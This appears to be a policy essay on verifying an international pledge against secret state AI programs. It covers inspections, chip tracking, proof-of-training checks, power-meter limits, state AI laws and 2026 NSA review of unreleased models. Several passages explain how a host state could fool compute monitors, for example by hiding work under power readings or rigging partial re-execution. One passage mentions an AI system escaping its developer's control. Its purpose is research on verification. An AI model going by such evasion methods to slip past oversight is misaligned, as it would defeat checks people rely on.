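Collateral inference is what a rival can work out from disclosed information beyond the fact it was meant to show. For a declared AI program, it starts with the address, though much of what an address reveals is already public. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI estimates the computing power of data centers from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and aerial images of cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, though the figure could be from 30 to 79 percent. A major intelligence service can presumably learn more than Epoch AI has.

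A declaration therefore reveals more about which data centers matter than about where they are. A country may have hundreds of large sites, and an attacker would like to know which one is training the next frontier model. Data centers have already become wartime targets. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). These were commercial facilities rather than part of a declared state program, so the attack doesn't show that declaring a data center makes it a target.

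Floor plans and suppliers' names would help a saboteur much more than an address would. A state can leave both out of its declaration, but inspectors who walk through the building may still learn much of this information.

Electricity use reveals the approximate number of chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) puts the power draw of 20,000 chips at about 30 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts each including overheads. At that rate, a declared 300-megawatt site could power about 200,000 chips. Changes in consumption may also show when a large job starts, stops or breaks down.

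A rival that also knows the dates of a training run can estimate how much computation it used. If each of the 200,000 chips performs 400 trillion useful operations per second for 90 days, the total is about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, six times the threshold above which an American executive order temporarily required companies to report their models. The rival would still not know how good the training methods were. If they were a year ahead of what it assumed, then at the historical rate of progress the run could be as effective as one nearly three times as large.

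An exact schedule declared in advance would also help a rival time theft or sabotage. Weights are most worth stealing when training ends, while sabotage has to come earlier to prevent the model from being completed. A state could instead report the run after it starts, or give only the quarter in which it expects to finish, but the warning would then be less useful to a rival with peaceful intentions.

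Repeated declarations reveal more than single ones. Soviet readers compared editions of the Smyth Report, and a rival could compare a program's chip counts from year to year. Daley points out that a series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its computers are. Analysts could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records. They could also store the data and analyze it again when better AI is available, so the host has to consider what its reports might reveal then.

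### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Some experts are optimistic that technology will ease the trade-off. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley accepts that remote sensors and automated analysis can replace some intrusive visits, but objects that the same analysis that helps find a hidden training run also extracts more secrets from harmless-looking data.

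He describes a loop in which a host that fears collateral inference restricts what it shares, the rival becomes less certain that the host is complying and asks for more access, and the host becomes more afraid. Better analysis may help the rival detect violations, but it also makes it harder for the host to know how much it is giving away. In the model, a new tool can raise both τ and *W*, and the deal fails if *W* rises too far.

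Domestic politics can make the loop worse. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and how much of that uncertainty to accept was a political judgment. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise cite every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that the agreement was useless.

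Daley's example is an agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, which would require much more than a promise to acknowledge each program. He assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A leading country that expected permanent dominance would have no reason to warn its rival, whatever monitoring technology was available.

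### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability, in which a monitoring system reveals only the answer to the agreed question and the host can check what the inspectors collected and kept. He does not expect this to stop all leakage. Several methods could help, though some are much closer to ready than others.

The oldest way to limit what an inspection reveals is managed access, in which inspectors see enough to answer the agreed question while the host covers or removes the rest. At a declared AI site, inspectors might count racks and check chips' serial numbers with screens turned off and unrelated equipment behind curtains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as usable today, though they require a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It reports that the most demanding kind of AI audit,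 which adds hardware tests and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

States could also ask a third party to carry out the inspections and tell the rival only whether the host is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both states have to trust the inspectors, and the CIA's use of the United Nations teams in Iraq gives a host good reason not to trust them.

An information barrier replaces the trusted inspector with a machine that takes a sensitive measurement but displays only a simple result, such as "match" or "no match." American national laboratories have developed such barriers for nuclear warheads, so that inspectors could compare a warhead with a genuine example without learning how either one works. The raw measurements contain so much data that it is hard to prove they hold nothing sensitive. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric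 Cryptography* (2026) describes a further safeguard, a mask of unknown composition that scrambles the measurement before inspectors can see it.

The AI equivalent would be a small, sealed group of computers that both states had inspected. The host would load its code and data, the computers would check them, and only the result would come out. The host would worry that a hidden channel might leak its model, and the rival would worry that the host had rigged the result. The check would also be harder than a warhead inspection, because deciding whether months of computing matched a description is harder than comparing two objects.

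Chip records would help answer that second question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features inside chips that could log their activity for later confidential analysis. States might not trust chips from a rival's suppliers, so they could instead attach separate devices to the cables between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that records a cluster's traffic, which both sides could compare with the declared work.

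The host could also prove how it trained a model without handing the model over. During training, it would save copies of the weights at regular intervals and give the rival a short fingerprint of each copy, called a cryptographic hash. The hash would not let the rival reconstruct the weights, but it would change if the host later substituted different ones. The rival would then choose some intervals at random, and the sealed computers would repeat the training in each one, starting from the saved copy. If the host had falsified 5 percent of the intervals, checking 60 chosen at random would expose it about 95 percent of the time. A host might still design code or data to fool such partial checks, and Baker and colleagues list testing for this as an unsolved problem.

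A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs, so nobody would need to repeat the calculation to check it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) demonstrates this for running a finished model, which takes far less computing than training one. A June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, therefore relies on repeating calculations until such proofs become practical.

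All these proofs concern the work that the host declares. The same chips could do secret work on the side, and a power meter seems a good way to catch this because every calculation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested the idea. Their model of a chip's power use is

*P* = *rF* + *P*<sub>0</sub>

where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy each operation uses, and *P*<sub>0</sub> covers everything else, such as idling and cooling. The meter shows only *P*. A cheating host can run its declared work more efficiently than the rival assumes, and spend the saved energy on secret work.

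Kimpson and colleagues measured how far *r* and *P*<sub>0</sub> can vary on Nvidia A100 chips. They calculated the most hidden computing that a power reading could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the declared number format. In the worst case, this share was 116 percent. It can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work may use a simpler, faster number format. The worst case may combine conditions that no real schedule can produce at once, but a deliberately deceptive schedule could still hide at least 41 percent.

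The figure fell to 5.9 percent with the tightest extra restrictions, which included the ability to repeat the declared work under known conditions. The meter alone reveals little about the model but catches little cheating, while the stronger check requires someone to run the host's own code.

| Check | What the rival should learn | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed inspection | Whether the equipment matches the declaration | Usable now, with long precedent in arms control |
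| Information barrier | Only a result such as "match" | Developed for warheads, proposed for AI |
| Chip logs and traffic recorders | Whether the computing matches the declared work | Some chip security features exist, but a full system does not |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the run happened as described | Proposed, with unsolved problems of deception |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a calculation is correct | Demonstrated for running models, impractical for frontier training |
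| Power meter | An upper limit on hidden work | Tested on A100 chips, weak without other checks |

Researchers have started to measure leakage as well as detection. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced the information leaked in six narrow verification tasks. This is evidence that designers can design verification to minimize leakage, but it does not show that a whole agreement could withstand a hostile state. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states could get around the technical checks until much more research and testing is done.

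Most of these methods would check things that a bare non-secrecy pledge does not cover. They also cannot find projects outside an agreement, and even the most open of the AI 2040 designs needs a separate method to do so.

### The second program

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared computing and looking for undeclared computing. The second task involves checking that known data centers are not doing undeclared work and that there are no hidden data centers. The traffic recorder and the power meter can help at known sites, but not at sites the rival doesn't know about.

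Counting chips connects the two searches, because a chip found at a declared site cannot also be at a hidden one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It estimates that investigators could probably trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and enough for ten sites with 100,000 chips each. The study describes a site of that size as difficult to conceal but cannot fully rule one out.

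A host might spread its chips across many small sites instead. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that about 235,000 places in the United States could hide a group of 16 chips. If a covert network used 130 of them, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A simple calculation puts the total at roughly 5,400 inspections, which implies a search of about two years. The estimate leaves out data centers and cryptocurrency mines, on the assumption that a treaty would already require states to declare them.

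That is a manageable number of visits for a large country, but they would take inspectors into thousands of buildings with no connection to AI. The inspectors would see far more of the country's industry than they would at a few declared laboratories, and the host would have to worry about what they noted down. Looking for a second program therefore makes the transparency–security trade-off worse, as looking for weapons in Saddam Hussein's palaces did.

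Insiders may provide better evidence of a secret project than inspections of buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI research needs relatively few chips and is harder to detect than the activities that earlier treaties restricted. It recommends secure, anonymous channels for whistleblowers who know of secret projects. Baker and colleagues say that such channels need little new technology but work less well when only a few loyal people know the secret.

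Suspicion does not always lead to an inspection, either. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, observes that states have tended not to demand special inspections of suspected violators backed by a great power. It proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This could help with computers that are already monitored, but it would not reveal unmonitored sites.

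For a non-secrecy pledge, the relevant τ in Coe and Vaynman's terms is the chance of finding an undeclared program. Inspecting the declared program may increase what the rival could gain from conflict while barely changing that chance. Suppose the rival thinks the host has a 20 percent chance of having a second program. If inspectors find everything in order at the declared laboratory, the rival's estimate should stay at about 20 percent, because the laboratory would look the same whether or not a second program existed. If a nationwide search that would detect an existing second program 70 percent of the time finds nothing, the estimate should fall to about 7 percent.

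## Which secrets a non-secrecy pledge can allow

A state that promises not to run a hidden AI program will still want to lock up its weights, its best training methods and its floor plans. The pledge therefore has to settle in advance which secrets it allows. Otherwise a rival can treat every locked door as a breach, and the state can call any awkward fact a technical detail. No government appears to have published a rule for this, so the test proposed here is this reference's own analysis. It asks two questions about anything a state might want to hide:

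1. Would hiding it leave others wrong about whether a program exists, who controls it, how large it is or what it is for?
2. Would revealing it help someone copy or attack the system?

A rival deciding whether to race, bargain or attack needs the four facts in the first question. Knowing only that the program exists is not enough. A state could announce a laboratory with 2,000 chips and then run 200,000 in it, hiding 99 percent of the program's chips without denying that the program exists.

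A rival can allow for information it knows it lacks, such as the training recipe. But if it mistakenly believes that a laboratory does only medical research, it can't allow for a cyberwarfare unit inside.

The second question is deliberately narrow, so that officials can't use it to hide information merely because it would embarrass them or weaken their bargaining position. The state should publish an item if hiding it would mislead people and revealing it wouldn't help an attacker. It may keep an item secret if revealing it would help an attacker and hiding it wouldn't mislead anyone. If both answers are yes, the state should look for a way to correct the false belief without helping the attacker, such as giving a range or a broad category, publishing later, or telling a smaller audience.

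| Item | Would hiding it mislead? | Would revealing it help copying or attack? | What the pledge should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Hardly, for a large program | Publish |
| Sponsor | Yes | No | Publish |
| Purpose | Yes | No, in general terms | Publish |
| Budget | Yes, about size | Only the breakdown | Publish the total |
| Computing scale | Yes, about size | A little | Publish a range |
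| Exact sites | No, if the totals are honest | Yes, though large sites are visible anyway | Secrecy allowed |
| Capability level | Often | Depends on the detail | Announce a few major thresholds |
| Serious incidents | Sometimes | Yes, until someone fixes the flaw | Publish after a short delay |
| Safety methods | Rarely | Mostly no | Secrecy allowed, but seldom needed |
| Military uses | Yes, about purpose | Yes, in detail | Publish categories |
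| Algorithmic insights | No | Yes | Secrecy allowed |
| Security layout | No | Yes | Secrecy allowed |
| Weights | No | Yes | Secrecy allowed |

Most rows in the table are easy to decide. For computing scale, a range is enough. Doubling computing power has historically been worth about as much as eight months of progress in methods, and the pledge already lets the state hide its methods. An exact chip count would therefore do little to improve a rival's estimate of the state's AI capabilities.

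A state could hide its safety methods without misleading anyone about the program's size or purpose, so a non-secrecy pledge need not require it to publish them. The state still has good reason to publish them, because outside experts may need to see them to find mistakes.

### Capability level

A state could be honest about all four facts and still surprise everyone with its next model, because capability is not one of them. The pledge should still cover capability to some extent, because rivals estimate it from computing power and will guess too low if the state's methods are better than they think. A new capability can also change what a program is for. If a research laboratory's model turns out to be capable of breaking into power grids, the laboratory becomes a possible weapons program, whatever its founders intended.

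How much a disclosure helps an attacker depends on how detailed it is. Suppose a state's model learns to find serious flaws in the software that runs factories. Officials could announce only that. If they also named the vulnerable product, they would help attackers the same day, and if they explained the technique, they would help a rival build the same ability. The bare announcement is safer, but rivals would still learn from it that the ability is possible, as other countries learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb was possible.

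A workable rule would list a few capabilities in advance and require the state to announce within a fixed time of one of its models reaching any of them. Good candidates are the ability to automate most AI research and to break security systems that other countries depend on. The state would not have to publish scores or test questions. If a company already sells a model with the same ability, the state has little reason to delay the announcement.

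Announcing a lead can also be dangerous, because a rival that learns it is a year behind may decide to attack while it still can. Kreps thinks uncertainty about rivals is more dangerous than the power of their technology, but nobody has tested this on advanced AI. A state that fears an attack could tell the rival's leaders about its lead privately instead. It could also leave capability out of its first pledge, which would make the pledge easier to sign but much less reassuring, because a sudden jump in capability is much of what rivals fear.

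### Military uses

Purpose is one of the four facts, so the pledge has to cover military work. A state that describes its program as scientific while using it to plan cyberattacks has misled everyone, even if it discloses every chip. But the pledge can let a state keep secret which weapons use the model, and how, because an enemy who knew this could look for inputs that confuse the model.

Citing "national security" would satisfy the requirement without revealing much, since the phrase covers everything from payroll software to nuclear targeting. It would be more useful for the state to declare which categories of work the program supports, such as intelligence analysis, cyber operations, autonomous weapons or the command of nuclear forces, without describing particular systems or targets. The state would give up little by declaring that the model has no role in nuclear command, and the declaration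 might matter a lot to a rival, although the rival would have trouble checking it.

The 1992 announcement of the National Reconnaissance Office is a partial precedent, since it described the office's mission but left out the satellites that intercept signals. Under the test, such an omission is harmless if rivals already assume the work goes on, but it breaches the pledge if learning of the work would change their view of the program's purpose.

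Offensive cyber operations are the hardest category to declare. As President Kennedy feared with spy satellites, a public admission might force a rival to react to something it had been willing to tolerate. In that case, a private declaration to the rival government would be better. It would correct the false belief of the people who decide whether to race or attack, though the public in both countries would remain uninformed.

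Purposes also change. A model trained to design materials may, two years later, prove useful for finding submarines, so a pledge should require the state to update its declaration when it adds a category.

### Thefts and accidents

If someone steals a program's weights, the state no longer has sole control of the model, and if an AI system escapes its developer's control, perhaps nobody controls it. Hiding either event would mislead other countries about who controls the system. But a public report can also lead other attackers to the same weakness before anyone repairs it. A short delay before reporting resolves most of this conflict, since engineers can usually fix a known weakness much faster than a rival can build a program around it.

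American state law covers less than this. California's and New York's AI safety laws both count the theft of a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an earlier text that the legislature has since replaced, also covered thefts that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. If a spy agency copied a model and hurt nobody, the company might therefore not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

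### What state laws let companies black out

The two laws contain a tested way to require publication while permitting some secrets. The main duties in *California SB 53* (2025) apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above US$500 million. Each company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased weights from theft.

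A company may redact parts of these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, so readers know roughly what is missing. It must also keep the full text for five years.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's redaction rule almost word for word, but the surrounding duties are somewhat stricter. The framework must describe the company's practices "in detail", and companies have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California.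 Large developers must also tell the state who owns them, and privately held ones must list everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent. The state office in charge can require further publication if it decides this would help safety and transparency.

For a non-secrecy pledge, the most useful part of these rules is that withheld information leaves a visible gap. A state could publish its declaration with a note that it has withheld the addresses of two sites to protect them from sabotage. A rival would then know that two more sites existed. The rules' list of accepted reasons for withholding information is less suitable, because "national security" could cover almost anything in a government program, including the program's existence, and "trade secrets" protects commercial value whether or not disclosure would help an attacker. A pledge should replace both reasons with the test's second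 question.

Another weakness is that the company decides what is necessary. New York's earlier text let the attorney general see the safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The replacement has no such clause. Illinois, by contrast, is the third state to regulate large AI developers and the first to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). The auditor must receive unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The company must then post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright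 Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so nobody knows yet how well it will work.

California's and New York's laws do not cover large parts of a state-backed program. New York's definition of a developer covers only nongovernmental bodies, which excludes federal laboratories. Both laws also exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A company must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. If it uses a model only internally, it sends the state confidential summaries of any risk assessments, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests.

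### The American testing framework

In 2026 the United States kept several AI secrets involving both the government and private companies. These secrets broke no promise, because the country had made no non-secrecy pledge and the companies had trained the models. They are still a good way to try out the test, because officials and companies had to choose what to reveal under pressure.

President Trump's executive order of June 2 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine advanced models before release. The White House finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework gives the government a 30-day preview of frontier models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and the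 thresholds for deciding which models to test are classified, but the framework itself is not.

The White House withheld the framework from publication without classifying it, so no official had to describe the damage that disclosure could cause, a step the classification order requires for classified information. A pledge that covered only classified information would miss this kind of secret.

Later that month the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, acknowledged a key role in the testing. Its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The public now knew of the NSA's role but still knew little about what the agency could do with the results.

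### The NSA's review of unreleased models

In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He could not establish why officials kept it quiet, though he thought the government had handled the encryption problem sensibly.

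*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, describes one use of this influence. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered codebreaking research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA had also shown companies proposed rules under which people doing sensitive cryptography work would need security clearances and the agency would see important findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

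The NSA replied on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and that it was working with AI laboratories against foreign intelligence services that target their models, research and people (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). In the passages Lotz quotes, the agency does not say whether it had held back models or asked for a pause.

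The pause is better supported than the claim that officials rejected several models. The two anonymous sources support it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees what in code-breaking research. The rejection claim rests mainly on VandeHei's account, which names no sources for it, although the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June shows that the government can have models withdrawn.

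### What the encryption statement withheld

The pause concerned weaknesses in the mathematics that protects internet traffic. On December 2 the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to switch quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The NSA said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). It didn't name the companies or systems.

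On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the American government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

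The companies openly withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and said they had restricted access to the findings. Their statement also left out, without saying so, the names of the affected algorithms and the models that found the flaws, any estimate of the computing power an attack would need, and any mention of a government request to pause research. The companies warned, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A reader who knew about the pause could take this as a complaint.

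By then, part of the secret was already public. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times had reported two days earlier that the companies' models were behind the warning. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and could not give details. He then advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key encryption in use, in a passage quoted by Tsai. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms.

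The test sorts these secrets as follows.

| Secret | Did hiding it mislead? | Would revealing it help copying or attack? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework's procedures and participants | Yes, about who controls the release of models | No | Should be public |
| Its benchmarks and thresholds | A little | Somewhat, since rivals would see which abilities worry officials | Subjects public, exact tests secret |
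| The NSA's influence over unreleased models | Yes, about control | No | Should be public |
| Why officials held back a particular model | A little | Often | Number of cases public, reasons later |
| The request to pause research | Yes, about control | A little, because it hints at a discovery | Public after a short delay |
| That the weaknesses exist | Yes, about capability | Yes, because it shows rivals where to look | Public after a short delay |
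| The affected algorithms and the methods | No | Yes | Secrecy allowed |
| The exact dates of discovery | Hardly | A little | Secrecy allowed |

The joint statement is fairly easy to defend, because most of what the companies withheld would help an attacker, and they were open about much of the secrecy. The government's silence about the testing rules and the NSA's power over releases is harder to defend, because that information describes who controls frontier AI and would not help anyone break a code.

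Under the test, the names of the affected algorithms can stay secret, because revealing them would tell attackers where to look and omitting them misleads nobody about a program. But system owners need to know what to replace. The test covers only the effects on attackers and on other countries' beliefs, not how much a government owes the people whose data is at risk. The conflict was milder than usual here, since officials could tell everyone to adopt the new standards without naming the flaw in the old ones.

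Vague disclosure also had drawbacks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was. Two days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic had announced a separate theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, and many readers could not tell the two apart. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. When officials admit to a secret but don't indicate its size, people may imagine something worse than the truth, and a foreign government could make the same mistake about an AI program.

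### Loopholes in the wording

A pledge that covers only organizations would let a state hide a second frontier model inside a laboratory it has declared. Suppose the laboratory has announced 200,000 chips, and a secret compartment uses a tenth of them. At 400 trillion useful operations per second per chip, the compartment could pass California's frontier model threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 145 days.

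The pledge should apply to models as well as laboratories. California's definition helps because it counts the computing used for the original training run together with that used for any later modification. Under this definition, a team that turned a declared model into a cyberweapon would have made a new frontier model, even if the conversion took a few hours. Declaring every modified copy would be unworkable, since a busy program may make thousands. The state could instead promise that its published total covers all compartments, and that no model in any of them serves an undeclared category of purpose.

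This would still allow some unacknowledged programs. A small team could adapt a declared model for a secret operation if the main declaration included cyber operations and the team's computers were counted in the total. The team could not train a new frontier model for an undeclared purpose.

A state might also use its declared program as cover. The United States launched its first CORONA spy satellites under the name Discoverer and described the launches as scientific research. Similarly, a state might publicize an AI laboratory for medical research to explain its large chip purchases, and say only true things about the laboratory, while its military used most of the chips elsewhere.

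To prevent this, the state has to promise that its list is complete and that it will not lie about what it withholds. California's law is again a model: it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Under a similar clause, officials could refuse to discuss a site but could not lie about its use. They would have to refuse consistently, because if they denied every false rumor and declined to comment only on true ones, each refusal would confirm the rumor.

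The American case shows that a pledge can leave a loophole if it defines "program" too narrowly. A state that promised to disclose only the laboratories it runs could still steer private ones through unpublished requests. If an agency can stop a line of research, demand the first look at results and block a release, it is at least partly directing the work. A pledge should therefore cover programs that the state directs and require the state to publish the powers it uses to direct them, though it need not publish each request immediately.

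A state can have legitimate reasons to delay disclosure, but it can easily abuse the delay. The companies had been talking privately with the government about encryption since the summer, according to VandeHei, so the public waited months. Part of that wait gave defenders time to prepare, but a state could use the same excuse to hide a whole program until it had succeeded. If an undeclared program had a 5 percent chance of success in each quarter, a three-month delay would leave a 5 percent chance that it succeeded before anyone else knew. A one-year delay would raise that to about 19 percent, and a two-year delay to 34 percent. These illustrative numbers suggest deadlines of weeks or months rather than the 10 years that American officials use by default for classified documents.

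Each kind of information needs its own disclosure deadline. The program's existence and sponsor can be public from the start, since large construction projects are visible early. The program might withhold capability thresholds for a few months. It should withhold an incident report only until the repair is finished or a set date arrives, whichever comes first. Someone outside the program should have to approve any extension, because its managers will nearly always want more time.

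That person could be a legislator. Members of Congress can read secrets that the public can't, so they could compare the public declaration with the classified details behind it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 some lawmakers were attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" while officials and companies worked on secret safety measures. Under a pledge, the relevant committees could certify each year that the declaration was complete, much as an Illinois auditor will see the full text and publish a conclusion. The state would also have to give up waived status for frontier programs, because that status limits knowledge of a program to a handful of members.

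A foreign government may not trust the other side's legislative committee, but every legislator who knows the truth could expose a false declaration, and opposition parties have a motive to do so. This remedy is much weaker in China, where the legislature has no opposition, so a pledge between the two countries would have to rely more on things outsiders can check, such as chip counts.

### Would such a pledge reassure anyone?

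Critics could object that a pledge with this many exceptions is worthless. A rival mostly fears what the models can do and how the military will use them, and the pledge would give it only broad categories on both subjects. Its intelligence service probably already knows the facts the pledge would disclose in full, such as the program's existence and its sponsor's name. A state that meant to cheat would also sign, because signing would not require it to give anything up immediately.

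The objection is mostly right about the signature. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a hidden program. If 90 percent of honest states would sign the pledge and 60 percent of cheats would, the signature should lower the rival's estimate to about 14 percent. If cheats are as likely to sign as honest states, the estimate should stay at 20 percent.

The pledge becomes more useful if someone later discovers an unannounced training center, because the center is then a breach whatever it was for. Without a pledge, the discovery would prove only that the state keeps military secrets, as every state does. A state that broke the pledge would risk exposure for as long as the program ran, but only if others had a fair chance of finding it. A pledge therefore deserves little trust without chip tracking, protected whistleblowers or some other form of detection.

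Allowing some secrets also makes the pledge easier to keep. A state that promised to publish everything would soon break its word to protect its weights, and rivals would get used to violations. If the pledge lets the state keep its weights and training methods secret, the state has fewer legitimate reasons to evade it. Inspectors who were refused access could ask which permitted secret the state was protecting.

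Some of the permitted secrets may be worth less than governments think. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the cryptography research that Americans could not, because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math", as Geo News reports. One of Reuters's sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, the answer to the test's second question can change from yes to no within a few months, and the state should apply the test again. Once a rival has a method, revealing it no longer helps that rival catch up, though it could still help criminals.

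The pledge doesn't reassure a rival that mainly fears the declared program. A government that expects a declared American or Chinese laboratory to give its owner lasting dominance will want limits on what that laboratory may build and how the state may use it, even with proof that no secret laboratory exists.
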